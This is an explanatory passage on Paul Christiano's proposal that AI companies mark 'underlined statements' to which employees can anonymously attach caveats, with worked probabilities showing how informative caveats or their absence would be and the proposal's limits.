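Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, has proposed a way for staff to correct their employer in public. Barnes summarised the idea in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. A company would mark specific sentences as "underlined statements". Employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, and the company would display these next to the statement.

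Barnes thought the idea would suit promises about when to pause development. A company might underline a sentence saying it will pause at a certain level of capability until it has a certain protection in place. An employee who knew that managers did not intend to pause could attach the words "I do not believe this." That caveat contains no internal detail, but it is much more informative than the same words in a resignation letter because readers know exactly which sentence the employee doubts.

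The absence of caveats would be informative too, because it would be some reason to believe an underlined promise. Suppose a statement is false, 50 employees know this, and each independently has a 5% chance of adding a caveat. The chance that at least one does so is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This system would give everyone in the company a safe way to object to a particular claim, whereas canary statements show the public who is free to speak.

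If only five people know that the statement is false, the chance of a caveat falls to about 23%, and those five may fear that managers will guess who wrote it. The most dangerous secrets are probably known to only a few people. In a large company, even true statements may attract caveats. If 1,000 employees can add a caveat to a true statement, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake or out of malice, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear. Readers would need to know how many people had objected, and ideally an outside checker would look into the serious objections.

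The company also decides which sentences to underline. It could underline "We take safety seriously", which is too vague for any employee to clearly contradict, and underline nothing about its compute budget. Readers should therefore notice what a company doesn't underline, and a regulator could ask it to underline particular promises.

Above all, the proposal needs the company's consent, because employees could add caveats without breaking their NDAs only if the company had agreed beforehand. It therefore can't help someone already in a dispute with an unwilling employer, and no leading AI company is known to have adopted it. A company that did would give its staff a way to embarrass their employer, which would be better evidence of its honesty than further promises from its executives.
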